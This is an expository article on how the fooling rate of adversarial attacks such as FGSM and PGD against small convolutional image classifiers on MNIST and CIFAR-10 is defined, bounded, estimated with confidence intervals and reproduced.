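# Measuring the fooling rate of adversarial attacks on small convolutional classifiers

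## What a fooling rate measures

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack changes a picture slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. The change is usually small enough that a person would still name the picture as before. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The fooling rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of test pictures on which the attack succeeds. Researchers use it to compare attacks and to judge how well a classifier withstands them.

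The classifiers here are small convolutional networks, which pass an image through a few layers of filters, each a few pixels wide. A filter slides across the image and gives a large output wherever the local pattern matches its weights. Later layers combine these outputs, and the last layer produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability.

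Most of the experiments use one of two public data sets. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Each data set has a test set of 10,000 images that the network does not see in training. A network's clean accuracy is the share of these images it labels correctly before an attack alters them. A small convolutional network typically reaches around 99% on MNIST and a good deal less on CIFAR-10.

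### What the attacker may do

A fooling rate is meaningful only in light of the rules the attacker worked under. These rules make up the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label. For a classifier $C$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, the altered image $x'$ must satisfy $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x') = t$. Hitting a chosen label is harder in principle, but Carlini and colleagues note that running a targeted attack once towards each wrong label sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because lowering the confidence in the right answer and raising it in a wrong one are different optimisation problems.

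Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither, so they train a substitute network, compute adversarial examples on it and try them on the target. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) adds two kinds of attacker who can only send queries to the target. One sees the output probabilities, and the other sees only the predicted label.

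Capabilities come down to how far the attacker may move the image. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, with one entry $\delta_i$ per pixel value. Two norms measure its size in most of this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows the faint overall change but not the single white dot, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse.

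Epsilon ($\epsilon$) is the largest perturbation norm the attacker may use. Its value depends on the pixel scale, so 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked MNIST networks with an epsilon of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, arguing that such a large value was justified because MNIST pixels are almost binary. Their CIFAR-10 epsilon of 0.1 applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't comparable to an epsilon of 0.1 on raw pixels.

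Epsilon also has to be small enough that the true label still applies to the altered image. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image flat grey, and then no classifier can beat guessing. People can often still read an MNIST digit under L-infinity noise of 0.3, according to Carlini and colleagues, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

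The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the training loss and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true label and propagates the derivative back to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ then gives a change of the full permitted size for every pixel value, up where that raises the loss and down otherwise. Some of the new values may fall outside the valid pixel range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used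 attack library, describes an option to clip them back into it.

The reason for the sign is a linear approximation. Close to $x$ the loss behaves roughly like

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for pixel $i$. Under an L-infinity limit each pixel has its own separate allowance, so the attacker gains most by spending all of it everywhere, and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum runs over every pixel, and this is how many invisible changes add up to a large one. For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the output can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs although the L-infinity size of the perturbation does not. Random noise of the same size has little effect by comparison, since its pushes cancel on average.

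The attack takes little compute and works on ordinary networks. With an epsilon of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%, and that of a maxout network (a neural network whose units output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 reached an error rate of 87.15%.

For logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single linear function, the approximation is exact and FGSM produces the most damaging perturbation that the L-infinity limit permits. In a network with hidden layers, the approximation is no longer exact. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the path between them crosses more such pieces than a path in a random direction. The gradient at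 the original image can therefore be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step. For example, a network might mislabel an image after a move of 0.1 along the FGSM direction but label it correctly again after a move of 0.3. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.3 would fail on this image because it tests only the end of the step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

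$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is again the loss, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The part inside the large brackets is an FGSM step of length $\alpha$ from the current point. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the nearest permitted image. For an L-infinity limit that only means capping each pixel at $\epsilon$ above or below its original value. Forty steps of 0.01 could carry a pixel 0.4 away from where it began, and with an epsilon of 0.3 the projection stops it at 0.3. (For an L2 limit the usual version scales the gradient to a fixed length in place of taking signs, and shrinks the total perturbation whenever it grows too long.) With one step, $\alpha = \epsilon$ and a start at the original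 image, PGD is FGSM.

Because the loss has many local peaks, attackers often run PGD from several random points within the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but acknowledge that their runs do not rule out isolated peaks with a far higher loss.

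FGSM and PGD look for an error within a fixed epsilon. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation of each image that produces an error. A single run gives a success rate at every epsilon, which is the fraction of images whose perturbation is no larger than that epsilon.

### Three quantities under one name

An attack turns each of $N$ test images $x_i$ into an altered image $x'_i$. Researchers count the attack's successes in at least three ways. Below, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

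The label-flip rate compares the network's two predictions with each other:

$$\text{label-flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i) \neq C(x_i)\big].$$

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, define the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), a study of single perturbations that work on many images, used "fooling ratio" in the same sense. The formula does not include the true label, so a change from a wrong label counts as a success whether the new label is wrong or right.

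The error under attack compares the second prediction with the true label:

$$\text{error under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i) \neq y_i\big].$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, defines the attack success rate as the share of all test images for which the attack found an error at a distance of at most $\epsilon$. One minus this rate is the robust accuracy. At an epsilon of zero, the robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy, so an image that the network already got wrong counts as a success at distance zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, writes the condition for success as a formula, but prints the clean image where the altered one should be. Taken literally, the formula would give the clean error at every epsilon for any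 attack that keeps within its limit. The accompanying text is about attacks that induce misclassification, so the formula is clearly meant to use the altered image. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all samples, and describes the result as robust accuracy seen from the attacker's side.

The fooling rate in the sense that the following sections use looks only at images the network labelled correctly to begin with:

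$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i\big]}.$$

For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of images the network classified correctly before the attack. For targeted attacks they divide by all $N$ images, so two columns of one study can have different denominators. The argument for leaving out the initial errors is that the attacker didn't cause them. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses a success rate because robust accuracy mixes a network's ordinary mistakes with its weakness under attack. The two measures are exact complements only when clean accuracy is 100%.

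An invented example shows how the three rates differ. A network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. Of the 100 images it originally got wrong, 60 keep their wrong label, 30 change to a different wrong label and 10 change to the right one.

| Quantity | Images counted as successes | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flip rate | 450 + 30 + 10 | 1,000 | 49% |
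| Error under attack | 450 + 60 + 30 | 1,000 | 54% |
| Fooling rate | 450 | 900 | 50% |

If every image that the classifier initially gets wrong stays wrong under attack, the robust accuracy is $a(1-F)$, where $a$ is the clean accuracy and $F$ is the fooling rate. At a clean accuracy of 99%, the choice of denominator hardly matters unless the fooling rate is very low. At a clean accuracy of 60%, however, a fooling rate of 50% corresponds to a 70% error rate under attack.

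Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers often, but not always, require the network to classify the original image correctly, and that some accept any image that the network labels differently from the original. Mopuri and colleagues tested their attacks on 10,000 images that the networks had classified correctly. All three quantities are equal on such a sample, which hides the difference between them. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check how each chose its images as well as which formula it used.

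### Why the figure is a lower bound

What a person relying on a network wants to know is usually its worst-case error, the share of test images for which some permitted perturbation causes an error, whether or not anybody has found it:

$$W(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } C(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i\big].$$

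Take one image and one attack $A$. If the attack returns an altered image within the limit and the network mislabels it, then a harmful perturbation exists, because the attacker is holding one. The image counts as 1 in $W(\epsilon)$. If the attack fails, there may be no harmful perturbation, or there may be one that the attack missed, and the image counts as 0 or 1 accordingly. So for every image the attack's count is at most the worst-case count. Adding up over the test set gives

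$$E_A(\epsilon) \le W(\epsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_A(\epsilon) \ge 1 - W(\epsilon),$$

where $E_A$ is the error under attack $A$ and $R_A$ the robust accuracy measured with it. The error that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the robust accuracy that a paper reports is an upper bound on the true one. The same reasoning, applied only to the images that were correct at first, shows that a fooling rate is a lower bound on the share of those images that some permitted perturbation could fool.

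The argument holds for any attack that keeps the altered images within epsilon of the originals and within the valid pixel range. It also requires the network to classify the same image the same way every time.

The fooling rate also doesn't limit how large the gap between it and the worst-case error can be. Trying every permitted image would close the gap, but there are too many. For an MNIST digit made of pure black and white pixels, stored in 256 grey levels, an L-infinity epsilon of 0.1 gives each pixel 26 permitted values, and the number of permitted images has more than 1,100 digits. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) calls exact verification computationally intractable in general, which is why evaluators use attacks and the lower bounds they yield. For some small networks, proofs called certificates give an upper bound on the worst-case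 error.

The paper that introduced FGSM includes an example of an attack that understates a network's worst-case error. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, a procedure known as adversarial training. Its error rate under white-box FGSM was 17.9%, down from 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Under a transfer attack, which used FGSM images computed on the original network, its error rate was 19.6%. Assuming the same epsilon in both tests, as the text implies, the new network's worst-case error is at least 19.6%, which is higher than the white-box result. Carlini and colleagues regard it as a warning sign when a white-box attack does worse than a transfer attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so the white-box attack is probably at fault.

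High robust accuracy can therefore come from either a strong network or a weak attack, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a fixed set of attacks cannot distinguish the two. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check, which is to modify the network so that it is guaranteed to have adversarial examples and then run the same attack on it. If the attack finds none there either, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

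### Five senses of generalising

The question of whether a fooling rate generalises has at least five different meanings, and the inequality is more useful for some than for others.

People most often use a fooling rate to judge how a network would fare against other attacks under the same threat model. A 95% fooling rate from FGSM shows that the network is highly vulnerable, whatever the result of further attacks, but a 5% rate shows only that FGSM rarely succeeded, and a different attack might succeed much more often. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest against every network, and advise against ever using FGSM alone. Even long runs of PGD can miss many adversarial examples. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) measured the L2 robust accuracy of an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, and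 the paper's own attack gave a figure over 22% lower than PGD did.

Every perturbation permitted at an epsilon of 0.1 is also permitted at 0.2, so the worst-case rate $W(\epsilon)$ can only rise or stay level as epsilon grows. An error found at one epsilon therefore remains valid at every larger one. A rate measured at a large epsilon gives at most an upper limit for smaller ones, and only if it is the exact worst-case rate. The measured rate of a particular attack can fall as epsilon grows, as can happen when FGSM overshoots. Carlini and colleagues treat any such fall as a sign of a flawed attack. Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defended networks can reverse when epsilon changes, so a comparison made at one epsilon may not hold at another.

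For other norms there is a conversion, though a weak one. For an image with $d$ pixel values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

An adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1 is also within an L-infinity distance of 1, which on a 0-to-1 scale permits any image. Conversely, an MNIST example with an L-infinity size of 0.3 has an L2 size of at most $28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$. Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of another class at less than 9. Both limits are so wide that they are nearly useless, so learning about a second norm requires running an attack in that norm.

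Applying a fooling rate to images outside the test set introduces sampling error. If the 10,000 test images are a random draw from a larger population, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, and with 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points. This error is often small compared with the gap between two attacks, and a larger test set does not close that gap. The standard error also applies only to images like those tested, and an average over ten digits can hide a much higher rate for one of them. Proofs are limited too, since a certificate covers only the images for which it was computed.

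Finally, a fooling rate applies to one set of weights, and a second training run with a different random seed produces different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture five times and got clean error rates between 0.77% and 0.83%, but similar error rates on clean images do not establish that the five networks would have similar error rates under attack. Testing that requires attacking each network separately. Reusing one network's adversarial examples on another measures transfer instead. In the same paper, examples built on the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of 40.9% on the original network, compared with 89.4% for examples built on the original itself.

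## A small digit classifier under one attack at seven epsilons

In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the neural network library PyTorch, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a small MNIST classifier with white-box, untargeted FGSM and publishes both the code and the counts. The tutorial runs the attack at epsilons of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. At 0 the attack changes nothing, so the result is the clean accuracy.

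The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and then 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which leaves 9,216 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, reduces these to 128, and a second one turns the 128 into ten scores, one per digit. The network has about 1.2 million weights, nearly all in the first fully connected layer. During training it uses dropout, which sets some values to zero at random. The tutorial switches dropout off before the test, so the network always gives the same image the same label.

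The test loop handles one image at a time. It first runs the network on the unmodified image and skips the image if the predicted label is wrong. Otherwise it computes the gradient of the loss, takes the FGSM step, clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and runs the network again. The printed accuracy is the number of images still classified correctly after the attack, divided by 10,000.

The network takes normalised pixels, which the code produces by subtracting 0.1307 from each pixel value and dividing the result by 0.3081. The code reverses this before the attack, so that epsilon refers to the 0-to-1 scale, and normalises the altered image again afterwards. It can still use the gradient with respect to the normalised pixels, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which dividing by a positive constant does not change.

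### From counts to rates

The tutorial prints the epsilons and the correct counts. The other columns are calculated from them, and the last is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for the fooling rate.

| Epsilon | Still correct, of 10,000 | Error under attack | Fooling rate | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,912 | 0.88% | 0% | n/a |
| 0.05 | 9,605 | 3.95% | 3.10% | 0.34 |
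| 0.1 | 8,743 | 12.57% | 11.79% | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | 7,108 | 28.92% | 28.29% | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 4,859 | 51.41% | 50.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 2,718 | 72.82% | 72.58% | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1,411 | 85.89% | 85.76% | 0.69 |

At an epsilon of 0.05, for example, the number of correctly classified images fell from 9,912 to 9,605, so the attack fooled the classifier on 307 images. Dividing 307 by 9,912 gives a fooling rate of 3.10%. The error under attack also includes the 88 images the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it is 395 out of 10,000.

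Write $c$ for the number of images still correct, $N$ for the size of the test set, $A$ for the number correct before the attack and $a = A/N$ for the clean accuracy. The error under attack is $E = 1 - c/N$ and the fooling rate is $F = 1 - c/A$, so

$$E - F = \frac{c}{A} - \frac{c}{N} = (1-a)(1-F).$$

The gap between the error under attack and the fooling rate equals the clean error multiplied by the share of initially correct images that are still classified correctly under attack. It is widest when the attack fools few images, which usually means a small epsilon. In the table, it shrinks from 0.85 percentage points at epsilon 0.05 to 0.13 at epsilon 0.3. The error under attack is more than a quarter larger than the fooling rate at 0.05 but nearly equal to it at 0.3.

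The gap also grows with the clean error. A network with a clean accuracy of 74% and the same fooling rate of 3.10% would have an error under attack of 28.3%, of which 26 points would be clean error. Such clean accuracies are common on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of FGSM on four image data sets, reports a clean accuracy of more than 74% for CIFAR-10 and a drop of 28.87% under attack. If the clean accuracy is 74% and the drop is in percentage points, the fooling rate is 28.87/74, or 39%, and the error under attack is 55%. If the drop is a proportion of the clean accuracy, these figures are 29% and 47%. On MNIST, with a clean accuracy near 99%, the two readings would hardly differ.

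This code can't measure the label-flip rate exactly, because it never attacks the 88 images that the classifier initially gets wrong and so records no second prediction for them. At epsilon 0.05, the attack changed the predicted label of 307 images and could have changed anywhere from none to all of the other 88, so the label-flip rate is between 3.07% and 3.95%. At epsilon 0.3, it is between 85.01% and 85.89%. Getting the exact rate would require deleting the line that skips the initially wrong images and storing each image's true label and its predictions before and after the attack.

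### One network, 3% or 86% fooled

All seven rows describe the same weights, images and attack. Someone could make the network look safe by reporting that FGSM fools 3% of the images, or fragile by reporting 86%. Both numbers would be correct, but a reader would learn very little about the network from either one without its epsilon.

Accuracy falls unevenly as epsilon increases. The network misclassifies 307 more images after the first step of 0.05, 2,249 more after the step from 0.15 to 0.2, and 1,307 more after the last step. Between 0.15 and 0.2, where accuracy falls fastest, a change of 0.01 in epsilon shifts it by about 4.5 percentage points, so even a small disagreement about how to measure epsilon would affect the fooling rate much more than the choice of denominator.

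These are net changes. Each epsilon is a separate run, and the code keeps only totals and a few sample pictures, so the results don't show whether FGSM fools some images at 0.15 but overshoots on them at 0.3. An error found at a smaller epsilon remains valid at a larger one, so an evaluator who saved the result for every image could count an image as fooled at 0.3 if it was fooled at that epsilon or any smaller one. This would require no extra computation and would give a lower bound on the worst case of at least 85.76%.

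At an epsilon of 0.3, the network still gets 14.11% of the images right. Random guessing among ten classes averages 10%, and on 10,000 images it would almost always give between 9.4% and 10.6%. The printed counts therefore don't support Inkawhich's remark that accuracy reaches the level of random guessing between 0.25 and 0.3. If accuracy kept falling as fast as in the last step, it would reach 10% at an epsilon of about 0.32. Accuracy at 0.2 is 22.5 percentage points lower than at 0.15, or 32% lower in relative terms, but Inkawhich gives the drop as 25%. Both remarks were probably carried over from an older version, which had the same wording around the results but used a much smaller network, with about 22,000 weights, on pixels without normalisation.

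Accuracy under attack can fall below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the attacker pushes each image away from its right answer. Ren (2024), in *Comparison of Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Handwritten Digit Recognition*, ran FGSM at the same seven epsilons and measured 6.1% accuracy at 0.3 on one of two networks. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against epsilon and extending the axis until the attack succeeds on every image. A curve that levels off before that point suggests that something is wrong with the attack. The tutorial's accuracy is still falling at 0.3, where its axis ends.

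A single number can also summarise the curve. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, take the area under the curve of accuracy against epsilon and normalise it. If $f(t)$ is the accuracy at an epsilon of $t$ and the range runs from 0 to $m$, their measure is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\int_0^m \frac{f(t)}{f(0)}\,dt.$$

Dividing by $f(0)$ is meant to keep a network from looking more robust just because its clean accuracy is higher. The ratio $f(t)/f(0)$ is one minus the fooling rate, so $1 - R$ is the fooling rate averaged over the range. Joining the tutorial's seven points with straight lines gives $R = 0.65$, an average fooling rate of 35%. $R$ still depends heavily on the range of epsilons. From 0 to 0.1, the same network has an $R$ of 0.96 and an average fooling rate of about 4.5%. Averaging over epsilons also doesn't make up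 for using a single attack, and Kunhardt and colleagues note that their measure is not meant to certify robustness.

### How far chance in the test images moves the figure

If the test images are a random draw from a larger population and the attack fools a share $F$ of $n$ initially correct images, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the population rate is

$$F \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}.$$

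For the tutorial's rate at 0.3, with $F = 0.858$ and $n = 9{,}912$, the formula gives 0.7 points either way. With 1,000 images at the same rate it would be 2.2 points, and with 100 images about 7. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so an interval half as wide takes four times as many. (Intervals for a single digit are roughly three times as wide as for the whole test set.)

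The formula breaks down for very low rates in small samples. If an attack fools the classifier on 3 of 100 images, the formula gives an interval whose lower end is below zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0 and 1, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. A sample of 100 images is therefore too small to distinguish a network that FGSM fools 2% of the time from one that it fools 8% of the time.

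At epsilons of 0.05 and 0.1, the gap between the error under attack and the fooling rate is larger than the sampling error of the fooling rate. From 0.15 upwards the gap is smaller, so using the wrong denominator introduces less error than sampling does.

### Attack runs and training seeds

A second run of the tutorial would give the same counts, apart from rounding differences between machines. FGSM involves no random choice, and the code's random seed only affects the order of the images and therefore which examples it saves for display. PGD with random starts can vary between runs because each start can end at a different altered image. An evaluator can measure this variation by repeating the attack, and can usually reduce it by using more starts. A related measurement suggests how quickly such randomness averages out. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes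 drawing 100 random samples from a 50-dimensional space of adversarial directions for one test image, and repeating this with ten seeds. The mean distance was 0.0933, and its standard deviation across seeds was 0.0007, less than 1% of the mean.

Retraining the network is a different matter. The interval of 0.7 points does not cover it, and Inkawhich attacks only one set of weights.

On MNIST there is evidence for both small and very large differences between seeds. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* compares five seeds for ordinary training and five for robust training. The length of the adversarial perturbation for a given image varied less across seeds than it did across images for a given seed. But this doesn't guarantee a stable fooling rate. If retraining the tutorial's network shifted the epsilon at which FGSM first succeeds by 0.01 for every image, the fooling rate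 at epsilons near 0.2 would change by about 4.5 percentage points, several times the sampling error.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports far larger differences, although it measured certified robustness rather than attack success. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers) on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. A verification program then tried to prove, for each of the first 100 test images, that no perturbation up to a given L-infinity epsilon changes the label. At an epsilon of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation across the ten networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for their clean accuracy.

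The differences in score come from the networks rather than from the choice of the 100 images. All ten networks were tested on the same images, and when Le and Cao split these into two halves, the networks' scores on one half had a correlation above 0.96 with their scores on the other.

The 28.9 points still can't be carried over to fooling rates, because the program had five minutes per image and some images without a proof may have been too hard to settle in that time. The average certified share fell to 22.3% at an epsilon of 0.008, whereas FGSM at 0.05 fools only 3% of images on the tutorial's network, which has a similar clean accuracy. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and FGSM is a weak attack, but it suggests that many proofs are missing because they are hard to find, not because adversarial examples exist. Le and Cao do show that networks with almost identical clean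 accuracy can differ greatly in another measure of robustness.

Kunhardt and colleagues designed an experiment that can directly measure how much a fooling rate varies with the random seed. They trained 20 copies of LeNet, an early, very small convolutional network, from 20 sets of random initial weights, and attacked each with FGSM at nine epsilons from 0 to 0.3. They used the same 20 sets of initial weights for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so that differences in starting values could not favour one data set.

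If the fooling rates of $k$ networks have a standard deviation $s$, the interval for the average fooling rate extends roughly $t \cdot s/\sqrt{k}$ either way, where $t$ is 2.26 for ten networks. If $s$ were 3 points, ten networks would give the average to within about 2.1 points, and adding more test images would hardly narrow the interval. A single network gives no estimate of $s$.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which tests networks with random noise added inside them, reports a 95% confidence interval for every accuracy under attack. The version without noise has an accuracy of 16% (interval 15% to 17%) under the fast gradient method, the family that includes FGSM, and 0% under PGD at the same listed strength. The first interval is correct for the fast gradient method, but it does not account for the choice of attack, and averaging over more images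 or seeds would not change that.

### What a reader needs to reproduce the figure

The first requirement is the pixel scale. If someone repeats the tutorial but adds the perturbation to the normalised pixels, an epsilon of 0.3 is only 0.3 × 0.3081, or about 0.092, on the 0-to-1 scale. Interpolating between the rows of the table, we estimate that the fooling rate would be about 10% instead of 86%, with the same network, images and nominal epsilon.

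Clipping must also use the right scale. On normalised pixels, black is about −0.42 and white about 2.82. Clipping these values to between 0 and 1 would turn black into dark grey and white into a medium grey of 0.44 on the original scale. A white pixel would move by 0.56, well beyond the largest epsilon in the tutorial, and the clipping would cause part of the measured damage. Readers can't determine either point from a report that gives only the FGSM formula and an epsilon.

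The fooling rate also depends on how many images are tested, which ones, and whether the attack skips those the classifier already gets wrong. The tutorial uses the whole test set and skips the images that are already misclassified. Attacking only the first 100 images could easily change the rate by several points, and also including the initially misclassified images would measure a different quantity.

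Finally, the reader needs the checkpoint, which is the file with the trained weights. Its name is not enough to identify it, because both versions of the tutorial load a file called lenet_mnist_model.pth and label the network LeNet, although one network has more than fifty times as many weights as the other. Publishing the training code and the seed may not be enough either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes experiments with pairs of training runs that used the same seed, but in one run a single randomly chosen weight was multiplied by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions on average, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. This was ordinary training without attacks, but it means that a tiny numerical difference can leave a second researcher with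 what is in effect a new network. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, along with the code and all settings of the attack.

### Small networks and FGSM in recent studies

Many papers on small classifiers still report only FGSM, despite Carlini and colleagues' advice against it. Ren tests a LeNet and a somewhat larger network on MNIST, gives the full curve for both and acknowledges that using one attack is a limitation. Ren reports no intervals and doesn't mention repeated training. Ren states that the larger network loses 90% accuracy at epsilon 0.3, but the accuracies in the table, 99.24% before the attack and 14.54% after it, give a loss of 85%. Ren seems to have rounded 14.54% down to 10% before calculating the loss. The resulting five-point error is about seven times the sampling error.

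Mehra, Thakar and Tokekar (2026), in *Adversarial Training Using FGSM Attack for Convolutional Neural Networks*, train three-layer networks on mixtures of clean and FGSM images and test them with FGSM. They define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial inputs that cause a wrong classification, which leaves unclear whether images misclassified before the attack count. Their main measure is combined accuracy on clean and attacked images, mixed in the same proportion as in training, so results for different proportions are hard to compare. For example, a network with 90% accuracy on clean images and 50% on attacked ones would score 70% on an even mixture and 60% on a mixture with three attacked images for every clean one.

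In Mehra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with 75% FGSM images in the mixture, the combined accuracy was 63% at an epsilon of 0.18, 35% at 0.2 and above 60% again at higher values. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, so it cannot account for a drop of 28 points. They seem to have trained a separate network for each epsilon, so the drop may be due to the epsilon or to one training run that happened to go badly. They also found that FGSM succeeded less often at larger epsilons, and took this as a sign that the training had become more effective. Carlini and colleagues describe another possible explanation: training on FGSM images can leave a network with gradients that point in useless directions, so that FGSM fails although adversarial examples remain. All the experiments used one fixed seed. Retraining at 0.18 and 0.2 with several seeds would show whether the drop was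 due to chance, and running PGD on the same networks would help to show whether the robustness at large epsilons is real.

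## Overall and per-class fooling rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Inkawhich's code counts all ten digits together. Its fooling rate of 51% at an epsilon of 0.2 could mean that FGSM fools the network on about half the images of every digit, or that it fools the network on nearly every image of five digits and hardly any of the other five. A separate rate for each class would distinguish these cases.

Let $A_k$ be the number of images of class $k$ that the network labels correctly before the attack, and $M_k$ the number of those that it mislabels afterwards. The per-class fooling rate $F_k$ and the overall rate $F$ are

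$$F_k = \frac{M_k}{A_k}, \qquad F = \frac{\sum_k M_k}{\sum_k A_k} = \sum_k \frac{A_k}{\sum_j A_j}\,F_k.$$

The overall rate is therefore the average of the class rates, weighted by each class's share of the initially correct images. Suppose a network labels 1,000 images correctly in each of ten classes, and an attack has a fooling rate of 25% in nine classes and 75% in the tenth. The attack fools the network on 9 × 250 + 750 = 3,000 of 10,000 images, so the overall rate is 30%, although no class has that rate. For someone who submits only images of the tenth class, the rate is two and a half times the overall rate.

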